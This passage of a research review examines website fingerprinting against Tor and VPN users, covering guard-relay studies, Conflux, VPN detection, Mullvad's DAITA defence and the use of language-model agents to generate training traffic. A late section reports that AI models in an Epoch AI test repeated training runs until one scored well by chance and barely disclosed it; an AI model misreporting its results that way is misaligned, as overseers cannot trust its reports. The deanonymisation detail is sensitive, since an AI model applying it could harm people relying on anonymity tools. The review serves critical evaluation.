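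The guard handled about 1.3 million client circuits a day, which would leave about 13,000 usable traces. If *r* were 10, nearly 1,200 of these would be visits to the 103 obscure pages, but the rule of thumb gives only about nine such visits. The classifier would find about eight of them and raise about 44 false alarms.

The cleaning could still have made recall look higher than it would be in practice. Almost all the automated visits passed the filters, but the genuine traces have no labels, so nobody can tell how many real page visits the filters removed. If someone stops a page loading early, for example, the trace may be too short to keep. An observer would miss that visit, but the study's recall does not count it as a miss.

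Data from exit relays suggests that the filters matter a great deal. In the GTT23 dataset recorded by Jansen and colleagues, about a sixth of the circuits from two of the busiest weeks carried at least 1,000 cells, but only 1% of circuits at the guard passed filters with a minimum of 200 cells. Part of the difference is due to circuits that Tor software builds in advance and never uses, which a guard also sees. Without labels, there is no way to tell whether these unused circuits explain the whole difference.

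### Newer attacks fail on an unfamiliar network

The team compared five attacks on the 2018 laboratory data and on the new data. In the last column below, the training and test data both include visits from Australia and Canada. All figures are F1 scores at *r* = 10:

| Attack | Laboratory data | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Both countries in training and test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 |
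| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 |

Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes, the two newest attacks, scored highest on the laboratory data, but across networks they found only 3.1% and 0.4% of the monitored visits, respectively. Laboratory scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing an attack here.

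Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes depend heavily on timing, while Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of incoming and outgoing cells. To test this explanation, the team added random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between the cells of the test visits. Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell by about 0.03, while Robust Fingerprinting's fell from 0.98 to 0.31. This was a severe test, because the delays accumulate and could lengthen the longest traces by about 50 seconds. Holmes's recall fell only to 0.79, which suggests that added delay does not fully explain its collapse between countries.

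A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Visits from the United Kingdom took about as long to reach the guard as those from Canada. When tested on Canadian visits, Robust Fingerprinting had an F1 of 0.547 if trained on British visits and 0.003 if trained on Australian ones. The 2026 drift study had also found that this attack failed when the user moved from Singapore to the UK, so the weakness is not limited to one team's data.

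Training on both countries made all five attacks effective again, though the test visits came from the same two countries. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can learn several networks at once, but not that training on many networks would make it work on one missing from the training data.

Network differences also undermine early recognition. In the 2025 benchmark, Holmes did well after 40% of the loading time. Across networks, however, its recall stayed near zero no matter how much of the trace it received, and Deep Fingerprinting needed 90% of the trace to reach a recall of about 0.8.

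### Six months of drift at the guard

To measure drift, the team trained on visits from its British browser and tested on new visits from the same machine two and six months later. It collected new background traffic each time. These are the F1 scores at *r* = 10:

| Attack | At the start | After two months | After six months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 |
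| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.956 | 0.827 | 0.653 |
| Holmes | 0.966 | 0.740 | 0.622 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.547 |

Robust Fingerprinting held up best in the drift test, although it had almost completely failed between Australia and Canada. A classifier that can handle changes in web pages evidently may not handle changes in the network. The drift test kept the network the same, so it does not show how an old classifier would perform on a user in another country.

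Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from 0.955 to 0.673, a larger drop than in its precision, which fell from 0.989 to 0.857. Shadbeh and colleagues conclude that its alarms remain mostly reliable, which is true at *r* = 10. But its false-positive rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points, so at *r* = 100, every 100 monitored visits would produce about 67 correct alarms and at least 80 false ones.

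### Conflux splits the traffic

Tor has since added Conflux, a feature that reduces congestion by dividing a user's traffic between two paths. The paths usually begin at different guards and meet at an exit relay, so each guard carries only part of a page load. Conflux therefore works as a defence against fingerprinting by a guard operator, although Tor's developers did not design it for that purpose.

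When the team trained on Australian visits and tested on Canadian ones, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 fell from 0.939 without Conflux to 0.379 with it. Tik-Tok's fell from 0.872 to 0.297. For about 65% of the monitored visits, the guard received less than half of the cells.

That drop is so large that Conflux probably caused most of it, but not necessarily all. The team had also compiled a new list of 112 pages and collected new background traffic, and either change could have made the task easier or harder.

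The protection is also incomplete, because a guard in a favourable position recovered much of the lost accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Robust Fingerprinting's recall rose from 0.522 to 0.881 and Deep Fingerprinting's from 0.189 to 0.736. The team created this position artificially for its own browser, so the experiment does not show how often a hostile guard would have the same advantage over real users.

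Some traffic still takes a single path. After removing abusive connections, the team judged that about 74% of the remaining circuits at its guard were not using Conflux. Many of these may have been unused, or may have led to sites hosted inside Tor, which Conflux did not support. Others came from older software, and a guard would still see all the traffic from each page those users load. Conflux also doesn't hinder an internet provider, because the provider carries both paths.

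### Why the exit-relay study found so much less

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why attacks succeeded in their study but did poorly in the 2022 one: the labels, the number of training examples and where the observer trained. They say they cannot determine which mattered most, because the earlier team destroyed its data to protect users.

A classifier trained at the exit learns one label per domain, and its training data may not include the page that matters. An attacker who loads that page directly can label it exactly. This helps an attacker find readers of one known page, but it helps much less for detecting any use of a site with thousands of pages. No experiment has yet isolated the effect by training the same classifier on the same visits with each kind of label.

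In the last phase of the 2022 study, some sites had only about ten visits, half of them used for training, while the guard study had about 200 per page. Having more training examples probably explains only part of the difference in results, since 48% of the pages in the guard study exceeded a recall of 0.75 with fewer than 20 examples.

The 2022 attacker trained at the exit and attacked at the guard, where the order and timing of cells differ. Shadbeh and colleagues doubt that this was the main problem, because the repositioning study by Jansen and colleagues used simulation to correct for the change of position and still reported a median F1 of only 0.35. But Jansen later found that the simulation distorted the traces, so we can't conclude from the low score that position is unimportant.

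Jansen's newer correction suggests that it matters a good deal. He trained a separate Deep Fingerprinting classifier for each of the 200 most popular sites in GTT23 and tested it on genuine traffic from later weeks, with every site at its natural share of visits. The correction, which also added variation in network delay, raised median recall from 0.22 to 0.66 but lowered median precision from 0.30 to 0.21. With thresholds chosen to maximise precision while keeping recall at 0.2 or more, it raised median precision from 0.23 to 0.49. Better training recovered many of the missed visits, but false alarms remained common.

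The most important difference between the studies, which none of these three reasons covers, is who made the monitored visits. In the 2022 study's main tests, real people made both the monitored and the unmonitored visits, so the tests measured how often a classifier recognised what people did on a site. The 2026 study measured how often a classifier recognised an automated page load. In a table comparing the designs, Shadbeh and colleagues list the 2022 tests as synthetic monitored visits against real unmonitored traffic, observed at a guard. That description fits only the last of the 2022 study's four phases, and only partly, because that phase was a closed world with no unmonitored traffic.

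Shadbeh and colleagues argue that scripted visits are similar enough to human ones. A person and a script send the same request, and the browser then fetches the page. Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and gives all its users similar settings, which removes much of the variation between users. They add that many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, are static. If an observer can recognise even clean visits to such pages, they say, Tor needs better defences.

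This argument is strongest when someone opens a page directly in a new tab and waits for it to load. It is weaker when they reach the page from elsewhere on the same site, because Tor Browser sends both pages over one circuit, so the trace begins with a different page and may contain several. The study did not test such visits, and GTT23 shows that genuine traces vary more in length than synthetic ones.

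### A test that would settle the disagreement

Shadbeh and colleagues say the next step is to test whether real visits with accurate page labels are harder to classify than synthetic ones. Volunteers could agree to record which pages they open while a guard records their traffic. Automated browsers would visit the same pages over the same period, and researchers would train a classifier on the automated visits and test it on both kinds. They could then change the labels, the number of examples and the training position one at a time, and measure false alarms on genuine background traffic as before.

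If recall on the volunteers' visits stayed near 0.92, the weak 2022 results would mostly be due to how that attacker trained. If it fell to Jansen's 0.66 or below, that would mean automated visits had made the attack look better than it is.

The 2022 team had decided against using volunteers because it considered them unrepresentative. For GTT23, Jansen and colleagues also objected that volunteers would distort the base rates and that studying people directly would add risk.

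Those are good reasons not to use volunteers to estimate how often people visit a site. In this test, their traffic would be used only to measure recall, and the false-positive rate would still come from genuine traffic. People who know they are being recorded may browse more carefully than usual, so the researchers would need to let them use the web normally for weeks instead of giving them a list of pages to open.

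## VPN traffic: what has been measured and what has not

Most of the results so far depend on features of Tor that commercial VPNs lack: uniform cells, a separate circuit for each site and three relays. A VPN usually leaves packet sizes uneven and sends all traffic through one tunnel to a single server.

VPN packets vary in size, which helps an observer. Only full packets reach the 1,400 to 1,500 bytes that Cui and colleagues give as the size of a VPN packet. A short request stays short inside the tunnel, so its size is a clue to what the user is doing. A VPN's single server also delays traffic less than Tor's three volunteer-run relays do, which probably leaves timing patterns clearer.

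A VPN normally sends all of a device's traffic through one tunnel, which makes website fingerprinting harder because a page load may overlap with a video call or a software update. An observer outside the tunnel sees a single encrypted stream, without the circuit numbers that help a Tor guard relay's operator separate page loads. To find visits to a website, the observer also has to reject traffic unrelated to browsing. The VPN's operator can see the destinations, so it has neither problem.

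Researchers who study VPN traffic use "fingerprinting" and "classification" to mean detecting that a connection is a VPN, identifying the type of application inside it, or identifying the website. A high score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of a high score on the others.

### Detecting that a VPN is in use

The strongest evidence on detection comes from a real internet provider. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues tested whether a provider could recognise OpenVPN, the most popular protocol among commercial VPN services (*OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, 2024, first presented in 2022). For a week in August 2021, they worked with Merit, a regional provider that serves about a million people. A filter checked the opening exchange of each connection for signs of OpenVPN. Other machines then contacted the suspected servers to see whether these responded as OpenVPN servers do.

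To measure recall, the team made its own VPN connections from inside Merit's network. The system identified 1,718 of 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN connections, or 86%. It also identified 73% of 2,020 connections that used modes sold as disguised or "undetectable".

To measure false alarms, the team ran the system on other people's traffic. About 10 million connections lasted long enough to inspect, and the system flagged 3,638 of them. The team found evidence supporting 3,245 of those flags. Even if the other 393 were all false alarms, the false-positive rate would be 0.0039% and precision would be 89%.

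Much of that precision comes from one device, a smart locker at a university that contacted its control server over OpenVPN every four minutes and produced 2,580 of the alarms. The team had supporting evidence for 665 of the other 1,058 alarms, so precision without the locker could be as low as 63%, which is still high for such rare traffic.

Xue and colleagues argue that earlier machine-learning detectors would raise too many false alarms on real traffic, where VPN connections are rare. Most studies of these detectors used the same laboratory dataset, in which VPN and ordinary traffic were balanced, and the detectors had false-positive rates between 1.4% and 5.5%. On Merit's traffic, even a 1.4% rate would have produced about 140,000 false alarms, compared with a few thousand VPN connections.

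The filter alone flagged 75,850 connections. The second step, contacting the servers to check whether they ran OpenVPN, cut that number by 95%. Website fingerprinting has no equivalent step, because a website responds in the same way whether or not a particular customer has visited it.

### Naming the type of application

In other studies, researchers try to identify the type of traffic in a tunnel, such as web browsing, email or a voice call. They often train a classifier on ordinary traffic, test it on VPN traffic and attribute any loss of accuracy to the tunnel. The two most widely used datasets do not support that inference, because their ordinary and VPN traffic came from separate recording sessions.

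Suppose a researcher records ordinary voice calls one week and calls over a VPN the next. By the second week, the calling app may have been updated, the network may be busier and people may be talking for longer. If a classifier does worse on the VPN calls, the cause could be the VPN or any of these other changes. The changes can also inflate measured accuracy, because a classifier trained to separate VPN traffic from ordinary traffic may instead learn to separate the two weeks.

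*TrafficInstruct* (2026), a dataset and benchmark from November, still contains ordinary traffic recorded directly over the network and VPN traffic recorded separately. For some of its older VPN email recordings, it is no longer possible to tell from the logs which filter the collectors applied.

Razooqi and Pekar (2026), in *Matched-View Cross-Domain Evaluation of WireGuard VPN Traffic Classification Using Early-Flow Fingerprints*, removed this problem by simultaneously recording the same traffic before and after encryption by WireGuard, a newer VPN protocol than OpenVPN. They recorded about 80 hours of traffic in a home with ten devices and matched more than 99.9% of the packets in the two recordings. Software read the unencrypted recording and labelled each flow (a single exchange between two programs) with one of 14 application categories, and they gave the encrypted version of the flow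 the same label.

They trained classifiers only on the unencrypted recordings and tested them on the encrypted ones. Some classifiers received 21 summary statistics for a whole flow, such as its duration and average packet size. Others received the size, timing and direction of its first 50 packets. Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, while the third method is a convolutional network:

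| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | Whole-flow statistics | 96.8% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | Whole-flow statistics | 94.2% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | First 50 packets | 94.0% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost | First 50 packets | 95.8% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network | First 50 packets | 96.8% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the 14 categories, and macro F1 is the average of their F1 scores. Both give a rare category as much weight as a common one, which matters because 86% of the flows were in two categories, Web and Network. A classifier that labelled every flow in those two categories correctly and every other flow incorrectly would be 86% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.14.

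The tree-based methods that scored 0.60 and 0.75 reached 0.84 and 0.93 with whole-flow statistics, so the low scores don't mean that these methods fail on VPN traffic in general. A decision tree treats the sizes of the seventh and eighth packets, for example, as unrelated inputs and learns separate cut-off values for each. WireGuard changes packet sizes and timing, so those values may no longer fit. A convolutional network depends less on each packet's exact position in the sequence. Razooqi and Pekar consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it.

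Even the best classifier had a base-rate problem. It recognised 99% of Email flows, but fewer than half of the flows it labelled Email were email. This is because it also mislabelled as Email 8% of the flows in the Unspecified category, which by these figures is about 15 times as large as the Email category.

The study is good evidence that WireGuard's encryption leaves application patterns largely intact, but much weaker evidence about what an internet provider could do. The training and test sets contained the same flows, before and after encryption, so the test did not cover unfamiliar traffic. More importantly, Razooqi and Pekar used the unencrypted recording to work out which encrypted packets belonged to each flow. A provider sees only the encrypted traffic, where the flows are mixed in one tunnel, and would have to separate them first.

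Application categories are also much broader than websites. Nearly half of the flows in the study were labelled Web. An observer can learn from that label that somebody is browsing, but not what they are reading. *DecETT* (2025) attempts the narrower task of identifying the specific app used inside each of five kinds of encrypted tunnel, including OpenVPN. An app's name can be sensitive in itself, but it does not identify a page.

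### Naming the website

Direct evidence on websites inside modern VPN tunnels is thin. *Fingerprinting VPN Traffic*, a small undergraduate project at the University of Rochester, compared classifiers on ordinary encrypted web traffic (HTTPS), OpenVPN and WireGuard:

| Traffic | Packet direction only | Packet length and direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| HTTPS | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| OpenVPN | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| WireGuard | 0.95 | 0.90 |

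The scores suggest that a VPN's encryption does little to hide which page is loading. But two results in the table are odd. Using only packet direction, the classifiers did much better on VPN traffic than on HTTPS, although a tunnel adds no information about the website. The tunnel may have combined traffic that HTTPS spreads over several connections into one sequence, or the recordings may have differed in some other way. Adding packet lengths lowered the WireGuard score, even though the classifier still had the directions. The project's largest training set had only 20,000 traces, so its results are a rough indication rather than a benchmark.

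The project also found that classifiers trained on traffic from one VPN company, such as ExpressVPN, worked on traffic from another, such as NordVPN. An observer might therefore not need to know which company a customer uses.

None of these scores shows how often an alarm about a customer's tunnel would be correct. Researchers would need to measure precision at a stated *r* while other applications use the tunnel. Recording both sides of the tunnel, as Razooqi and Pekar did, would let them separate the effects of encryption and mixed traffic. They could test a classifier on each page load with its packets already picked out, then on the same page load in the full stream.

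### DAITA, a defence against traffic analysis

Mullvad, a Swedish VPN company, sells protection against this kind of attack under the name Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis (DAITA). The "AI" in the name refers to classifiers like those in the studies above. TechRadar's *Mullvad VPN promises to be even better at protecting you against AI* dates the first release to May 2024. The second version followed in March 2025.

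DAITA makes all packets the same size and adds dummy packets, both as background noise and during bursts of activity. Mullvad's *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms* explains that the first version applied the same rules for inserting dummy packets to every connection, which made attacks easier to design. In the second version, the server picks one of thousands of configurations each time a device connects. Mullvad also says the update halved the number of dummy packets without weakening protection.

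Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) describe the technology behind it in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*. They generate random sets of rules for adding dummy packets or delaying real ones, and keep those whose overhead stays within set limits. An attacker can't train on the exact defence a connection will use, because each connection may get a different one.

They tested the approach in simulation, on recorded Tor visits to 95 sites in a closed world. These are the results for Laserbeak, a recent neural-network attack:

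| Defence | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, extended training | Extra data | Extra time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.4% | 96.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random dummy packets | 75.2% | 93.5% | 59% | 0% |
| Random dummy packets and delays | 25.2% | 71.8% | 98% | 68% |

Extended training continued on newly generated defences until the attack stopped improving. Against this attack, dummy packets alone gave almost no protection. Delays helped much more but slowed the traffic. With a simulated network bottleneck, even the defence without deliberate delays made traffic 44% slower.

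Mullvad's description of version 2 mentions uniform packet sizes and dummy packets but not delays, so the middle row is probably the closer guide. It is still indirect, because the recordings came from Tor, where all cells are already the same size, and the simulated attacker saw each page load separately.

*Website fingerprinting on Nym* tested attacks on web browsing over Nym, an anonymity network originally designed for messaging that adds dummy traffic and delays. The attacks still worked, and the delays made them more effective.

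Tobias Pulls, who helped develop DAITA, also carried out the early evaluation that Mullvad publicised in *Evaluating using the first eight DAITA servers*. The closest thing to an outside test is Henriksson and Liman's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Evaluating VPN Defenses Against Video Fingerprinting* (2026), although Pulls and a Mullvad employee advised them. Henriksson and Liman tested the live service with streamed video instead of websites.

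A streaming service sends a video in segments of a few seconds each. The sizes of the segments depend on the content, so the sequence of bursts can identify the video. Henriksson and Liman used an attack that Björklund Hultman and Duvignau had published in *Endangered Privacy*, and played videos from SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, for up to ten minutes each:

| Protection | Identified in the first run | Identified in the second run |
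|---|---:|---:|
| Mullvad without DAITA | 93 of 100 | 75 of 80 |
| Mullvad with DAITA | 0 of 100 | 58 of 82 |

With a looser threshold, the attack identified 68 of the 82 DAITA videos in the second run, or 83%.

The results probably differed because the students kept a single VPN connection open throughout each DAITA run. DAITA picks its configuration when a device connects, so each run tested only one of the thousands available. One apparently stopped the attack and the other mostly failed. The second run also had less background traffic, which may have helped the attack, but the result without DAITA hardly changed. Two configurations are too few to estimate how well DAITA protects users on average. Reconnecting before each video would have tested many more.

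In a separate test, the students padded packets from unprotected streams to one size and added nothing else. The attack still identified 98% of the videos. Uniform packet sizes alone therefore do little against an attack that relies on bursts.

DAITA also increases data use. In the second run, when the students played the same videos with and without it, the average recording grew by 48%, from 244 to 361 megabytes. In the first run the average grew by 80%, but the videos played with and without DAITA were different.

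The thesis measured how often the attack recognised SVT videos, but not how often it would raise false alarms on other traffic. *Open-World Video Stream Fingerprinting* (2025) found that training a classifier in one place and using it in another raised the false-positive rate as much as 50-fold for some pairs of locations, while closed-world accuracy stayed above 99%.

### What VPN blocking reveals about a state's abilities

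Governments and internet providers were restricting VPNs well before the recent classifiers appeared. Xue and colleagues report that China had ordered providers to report and block personal VPN use, and that Russia and India had proposed blocking VPN services. Rain, a South African provider, slowed VPN connections by more than 90% in 2021 to enforce its data plan limits. None of these measures requires knowing which websites a customer visits.

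A blocked VPN does not prove that anyone analysed its traffic, because a censor can block addresses known to belong to VPN companies, or the companies' own websites. More capable censors do inspect traffic. China's Great Firewall has targeted Tor and Shadowsocks, another tool for getting around censorship, with a two-step system like the one at Merit. This shows that it can recognise the tools, which is much easier than recognising a page loaded through them.

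Blocking a VPN also does not prove that a state cannot identify the websites people visit through it. A censor with a reliable website classifier could interrupt only visits to banned sites, but it might still block the whole VPN because that pushes people back onto connections whose destinations it can see directly.

An authority that detects VPN traffic can identify which customers' tunnels to examine, but this eases the base-rate problem only if VPN users visit the monitored sites more often than other customers do.

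Where using a VPN is illegal, being detected using one can be enough to put someone at risk. Pulls and colleagues think their changes to WireGuard probably make censorship easier, so DAITA may make a person's browsing harder to identify but their VPN use easier to detect.

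## Language-model agents as a source of training traffic: a measured case of AI assistance

The "AI" in DAITA's name refers to classifiers that analyse traffic, but "AI-enabled deanonymisation" can also involve general models such as Claude or GPT. Deep Fingerprinting is a specialised classifier that can only match a traffic trace to a site. A general model could help someone build such a classifier, gather data for it or interpret its alarms, and a misuse evaluation of the model should score only that help.

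If a chatbot helps someone run Deep Fingerprinting on the public traces, the 98.3% accuracy comes from a classifier whose code has been public for years. The chatbot's contribution is what the person could not have done without it, which might be an afternoon's work or the whole project.

In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents browse the web to produce training traffic. They then tested how well specialised classifiers trained on that traffic could label traffic from real people.

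### People, scripts and agents

The team suspected that scripted browsers no longer produce useful training data because modern websites depend so heavily on what the user does. On YouTube or Reddit, people can scroll, search and watch for a long time without opening a new page. In more than 60% of the recorded sessions, participants spent over ten minutes on a single page. Such traffic has no clear page loads to separate, so the team cut each recording into blocks of equal length and used the classifiers to identify only the site.

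Song and colleagues paid 30 people to browse 20 popular sites for more than 100 hours in total. On each site, participants completed a few set tasks, such as searching for a product, and then browsed freely. Their browsing produced about 800 blocks per site. Scripted browsers produced 8,000 blocks per site, and agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 1,000 blocks for each of 10 sites.

The team first tested nine published classifiers without any agent traffic. These are the F1 scores for five of them:

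| Classifier | Scripts, tested on scripts | People, tested on the same people | People, tested on a new person | Scripts, tested on people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NetCLR | 0.989 | 0.769 | 0.482 | 0.037 |
| Triplet Fingerprinting | 0.983 | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.034 |
| WFNet | 0.965 | 0.737 | 0.495 | 0.096 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.487 | 0.031 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.815 | 0.800 | 0.505 | 0.035 |

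The scores in the second column are probably too high, because blocks from one person's visit to a site could be in both the training and the test data. The third column represents an observer who trains on some people and watches others. No classifier in that column had an F1 much above 0.5.

In the last column, the classifiers correctly identified between 4% and 10% of the blocks from a typical site. Guessing among 20 sites would get 5% right, so training on scripted traffic did almost nothing to help them recognise sites from people's traffic.

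Agent traffic worked much better than scripted traffic. The team tested it with lists of 5 and 10 sites, always on a person whose traffic was not in the training data. With 5 sites, adding agent traffic to other people's traffic raised NetCLR's accuracy from 53.6% to 77.3% and Tik-Tok's from 50.3% to 84.9%, the highest figure in the paper's text. Agent traffic alone gave 51.8% for NetCLR, 60.3% for TMWF and 74.4% for WFNet. Most classifiers trained on scripted traffic stayed at or below 17%, even with eight times as many examples.

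### What the headline compares

The paper's abstract contrasts accuracy under 10% for scripted traffic with accuracy "into the 80% range" for agent traffic, but these figures come from different tests. The first test used 20 sites and classifiers trained without human traffic. The second used fewer sites and classifiers trained on both human and agent traffic. Random guessing would score 5% on 20 sites and 20% on 5.

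Two narrower, fairer comparisons still show large improvements. Training on agent traffic alone often did about three times as well as training on scripted traffic alone, and adding agent traffic to human data raised accuracy by roughly 25 to 35 percentage points.

The second improvement may come partly from having more training data. Adding the agent traffic could more than double the number of training examples, and the team did not report adding the same amount of scripted or human traffic for comparison. Accuracy also kept rising as the team increased the agent traffic from 300 to 1,000 blocks per site.

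The scripted browser may also have been an unusually weak baseline. Song and colleagues say in one passage that the script chose products, played videos and paused at random, but in another that it loaded a page and moved on after a fixed time. If the second description is right, a more elaborate script might have closed part of the gap at almost no cost. However, the exit-relay study by Cherubin and colleagues also found that scripted page loads were poor training data for genuine Tor traffic.

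Song and colleagues suggest that agents can cover a wider range of behaviour than real participants. In their example, WFNet scored 74.4% on 10 sites when trained on agent traffic and 62.1% when trained on human traffic. But the same classifier, trained on human traffic, recognised 74% of blocks when tested on all 20 sites, which should have been harder. Either the 10 sites were unusually difficult or the 62.1% is unreliable, so the result is weak evidence that agents produce better training data than people.

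The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the accuracy of scripted training. It reports under 10% in one place, under 15% in another and up to 17% in a third, perhaps because the lists of sites had different lengths. Scripts did badly by any of these figures.

### No Tor, no VPN and no other websites

None of the traffic passed through Tor or a VPN. Participants used an ordinary Chromium browser on a university's wireless network. Tor and VPNs appear only in the description of the imagined attacker, who might observe traffic from an internet provider, a Tor guard relay or a VPN's exit. The introduction also describes an observer who can identify websites by their destination addresses. Such an observer would have little use for a fingerprinting classifier.

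The classifiers also received packet sizes, which Tor hides by using cells of uniform size. The result is therefore more relevant to VPNs than to Tor, but each block in the experiment came from one person using one site, not from a tunnel shared with other applications.

Agents might still produce better Tor training data than scripts do. This would be hard to check because, while a designer can compare an agent's shopping with that of real shoppers, nobody has good data on how people browse over Tor.

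The participants' browsing was also somewhat artificial. They worked in a laboratory with an unpersonalised browser, knew that researchers were recording them, and were told not to enter personal information. Everyone did the same assigned tasks on each site, which probably made their traffic more alike than it would have been at home.

Most importantly, the test was a closed world of at most 20 sites. The classifiers never had to reject a visit to a site outside the list, so the study has no false-positive rate, and without one nobody can calculate precision at any value of *r*. An accuracy of 84.9% among so few sites is compatible with almost any share of false alarms in an open world.

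Song and colleagues call open-world evaluation an unsolved challenge and attribute this to the cost of running agents on thousands of sites. At their quoted rate of $10 per gigabyte and about 7 gigabytes per site, 5,000 monitored sites would cost about $350,000. But unmonitored sites need far fewer examples each, so a modest open-world test should have been affordable, even if one with thousands of monitored sites was not.

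### Which part of the attack became cheaper

The paper puts the cost of traffic at about $35 per gigabyte from people and $10 from agents. Elsewhere it gives lower figures for ten gigabytes: $80 to $300 from people ($8 to $30 per gigabyte) and under $30 from agents (under $3 per gigabyte). Agents are cheaper in both cases, but the size of the saving is uncertain. Scripted traffic cost almost nothing because the team used university servers and bandwidth.

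At the first set of prices, the agent dataset for 10 sites would cost about $700, and the same volume of human traffic about $2,450. The difference would matter little to a state agency but more to someone working alone, who would also avoid recruiting and supervising dozens of people by using agents. Because websites change, an observer would have to pay for new training data repeatedly, so a lower price per round could let a small operation run longer.

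The agents eased the shortage of training traffic that resembles human browsing. The observer still needs a place to watch the target's connection, such as a guard relay or an internet provider, and the agents do not provide one.

Agents also do not reveal which sites the target visited. The attacker knows which sites an agent visits, but that was also true of scripts. Without true labels for strangers' visits, the attacker cannot tell whether a classifier that works on agents' traffic also works on strangers' traffic. Song and colleagues could measure this only because they had paid 30 people to browse and knew which sites those people visited.

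Visits to most monitored sites also still have a low base rate. The study did not measure false alarms, so it does not show whether training on agent traffic would make an alarm more reliable.

Three of the four researchers have since used agents to produce a dataset with roughly 16 times as many packets as the 2025 agent dataset. For *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) had agents browse 10 sites in 15 styles, including those of a price-sensitive shopper and a sceptical fact-checker. The dataset has about 800,000 short blocks of traffic. A classifier given blocks from all the sites identified the browsing style with about 84% accuracy.

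That result shows that agents with different instructions produce different traffic, but not that an observer could tell real shoppers from real fact-checkers, because the training and test traffic both came from agents. The 2025 study is better evidence about people, since it tested on them. Song, Wang and Martin do not claim that agents imitate every aspect of human behaviour, and they leave calibration against real traffic to future work.

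The classifier also assigned 34% of blocks from unfamiliar styles to one of the 15 known ones. The researchers argue that even a wrong label can be useful for profiling if the assigned style resembles the true one. A wrong label could also leave the person being profiled with a false description that they never see and cannot correct.

### Could a general model rebuild a published classifier?

In the 2025 study, human experts designed the experiment and specialised classifiers did the fingerprinting, so the study does not test whether a general model could do the experts' work. The closest evidence comes from 2026 tests of AI agents on machine-learning research, where the results depend heavily on how much of the work already existed.

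The easiest task is to rerun code that a paper's authors have released. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, report that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task. Their own benchmark is harder. It uses 100 machine-learning papers from 2025 and asks agents to reproduce a specific result from each, without a prepared software environment:

| What the paper's authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
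|---|---:|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The four models tested were not the strongest available, so a leading model would probably do better. Deep Fingerprinting is also likely to be easier to reproduce than most of these papers, because its code and data are public and other researchers, including the Stanford students, have rebuilt or retrained it many times.

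Other researchers report higher success rates. In *RepLLM*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a multi-agent system that turns networking papers into working code. They say it can reproduce 95% of the original benchmarks in about two hours, and that machine-learning results are generally easier to replicate than network systems. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, released twelve case studies produced with a coding agent. Differences in the choice of papers and the definition of success probably explain much of the gap between 95% and 15%, so neither figure is a good estimate for a fingerprinting classifier.

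The agent's most common mistake in RECLAIM, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Such a check can expose errors like the students' early confusion of network packets with Tor cells. Someone who relied on an agent and did not know what accuracy to expect might have kept the faulty version.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models that worked as well as a recent one they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the recent method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Later models that probably knew the method from their training data also failed to match its original score, as did Fable 5 when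 it was given the paper.

The last result is the most relevant to published classifiers because it shows that a model can fail to reproduce a method's performance even when given a full description of the method. But the method tested trains large language models, which takes far more computation and leaves more room for error than training Deep Fingerprinting. The result therefore doesn't show that current models can't rebuild a small, well-known classifier.

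Both models in Epoch AI's main test also exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and at most mentioned this in passing. Similar behaviour would be hard to detect in a fingerprinting attack, where the observer has no true labels for the target's traffic. An inexperienced user might trust a reported accuracy of 95% and accuse people based on it.

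Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar divide between engineering and research. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, criticising the choice of data and experiments and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Designing a convincing open-world test takes the same kind of judgement, as the disagreements between fingerprinting studies show.

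Agents are improving quickly, so these results may not hold for long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's own researchers use agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but staff chose which tasks to hand over, so this is not a success rate for research tasks in general. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

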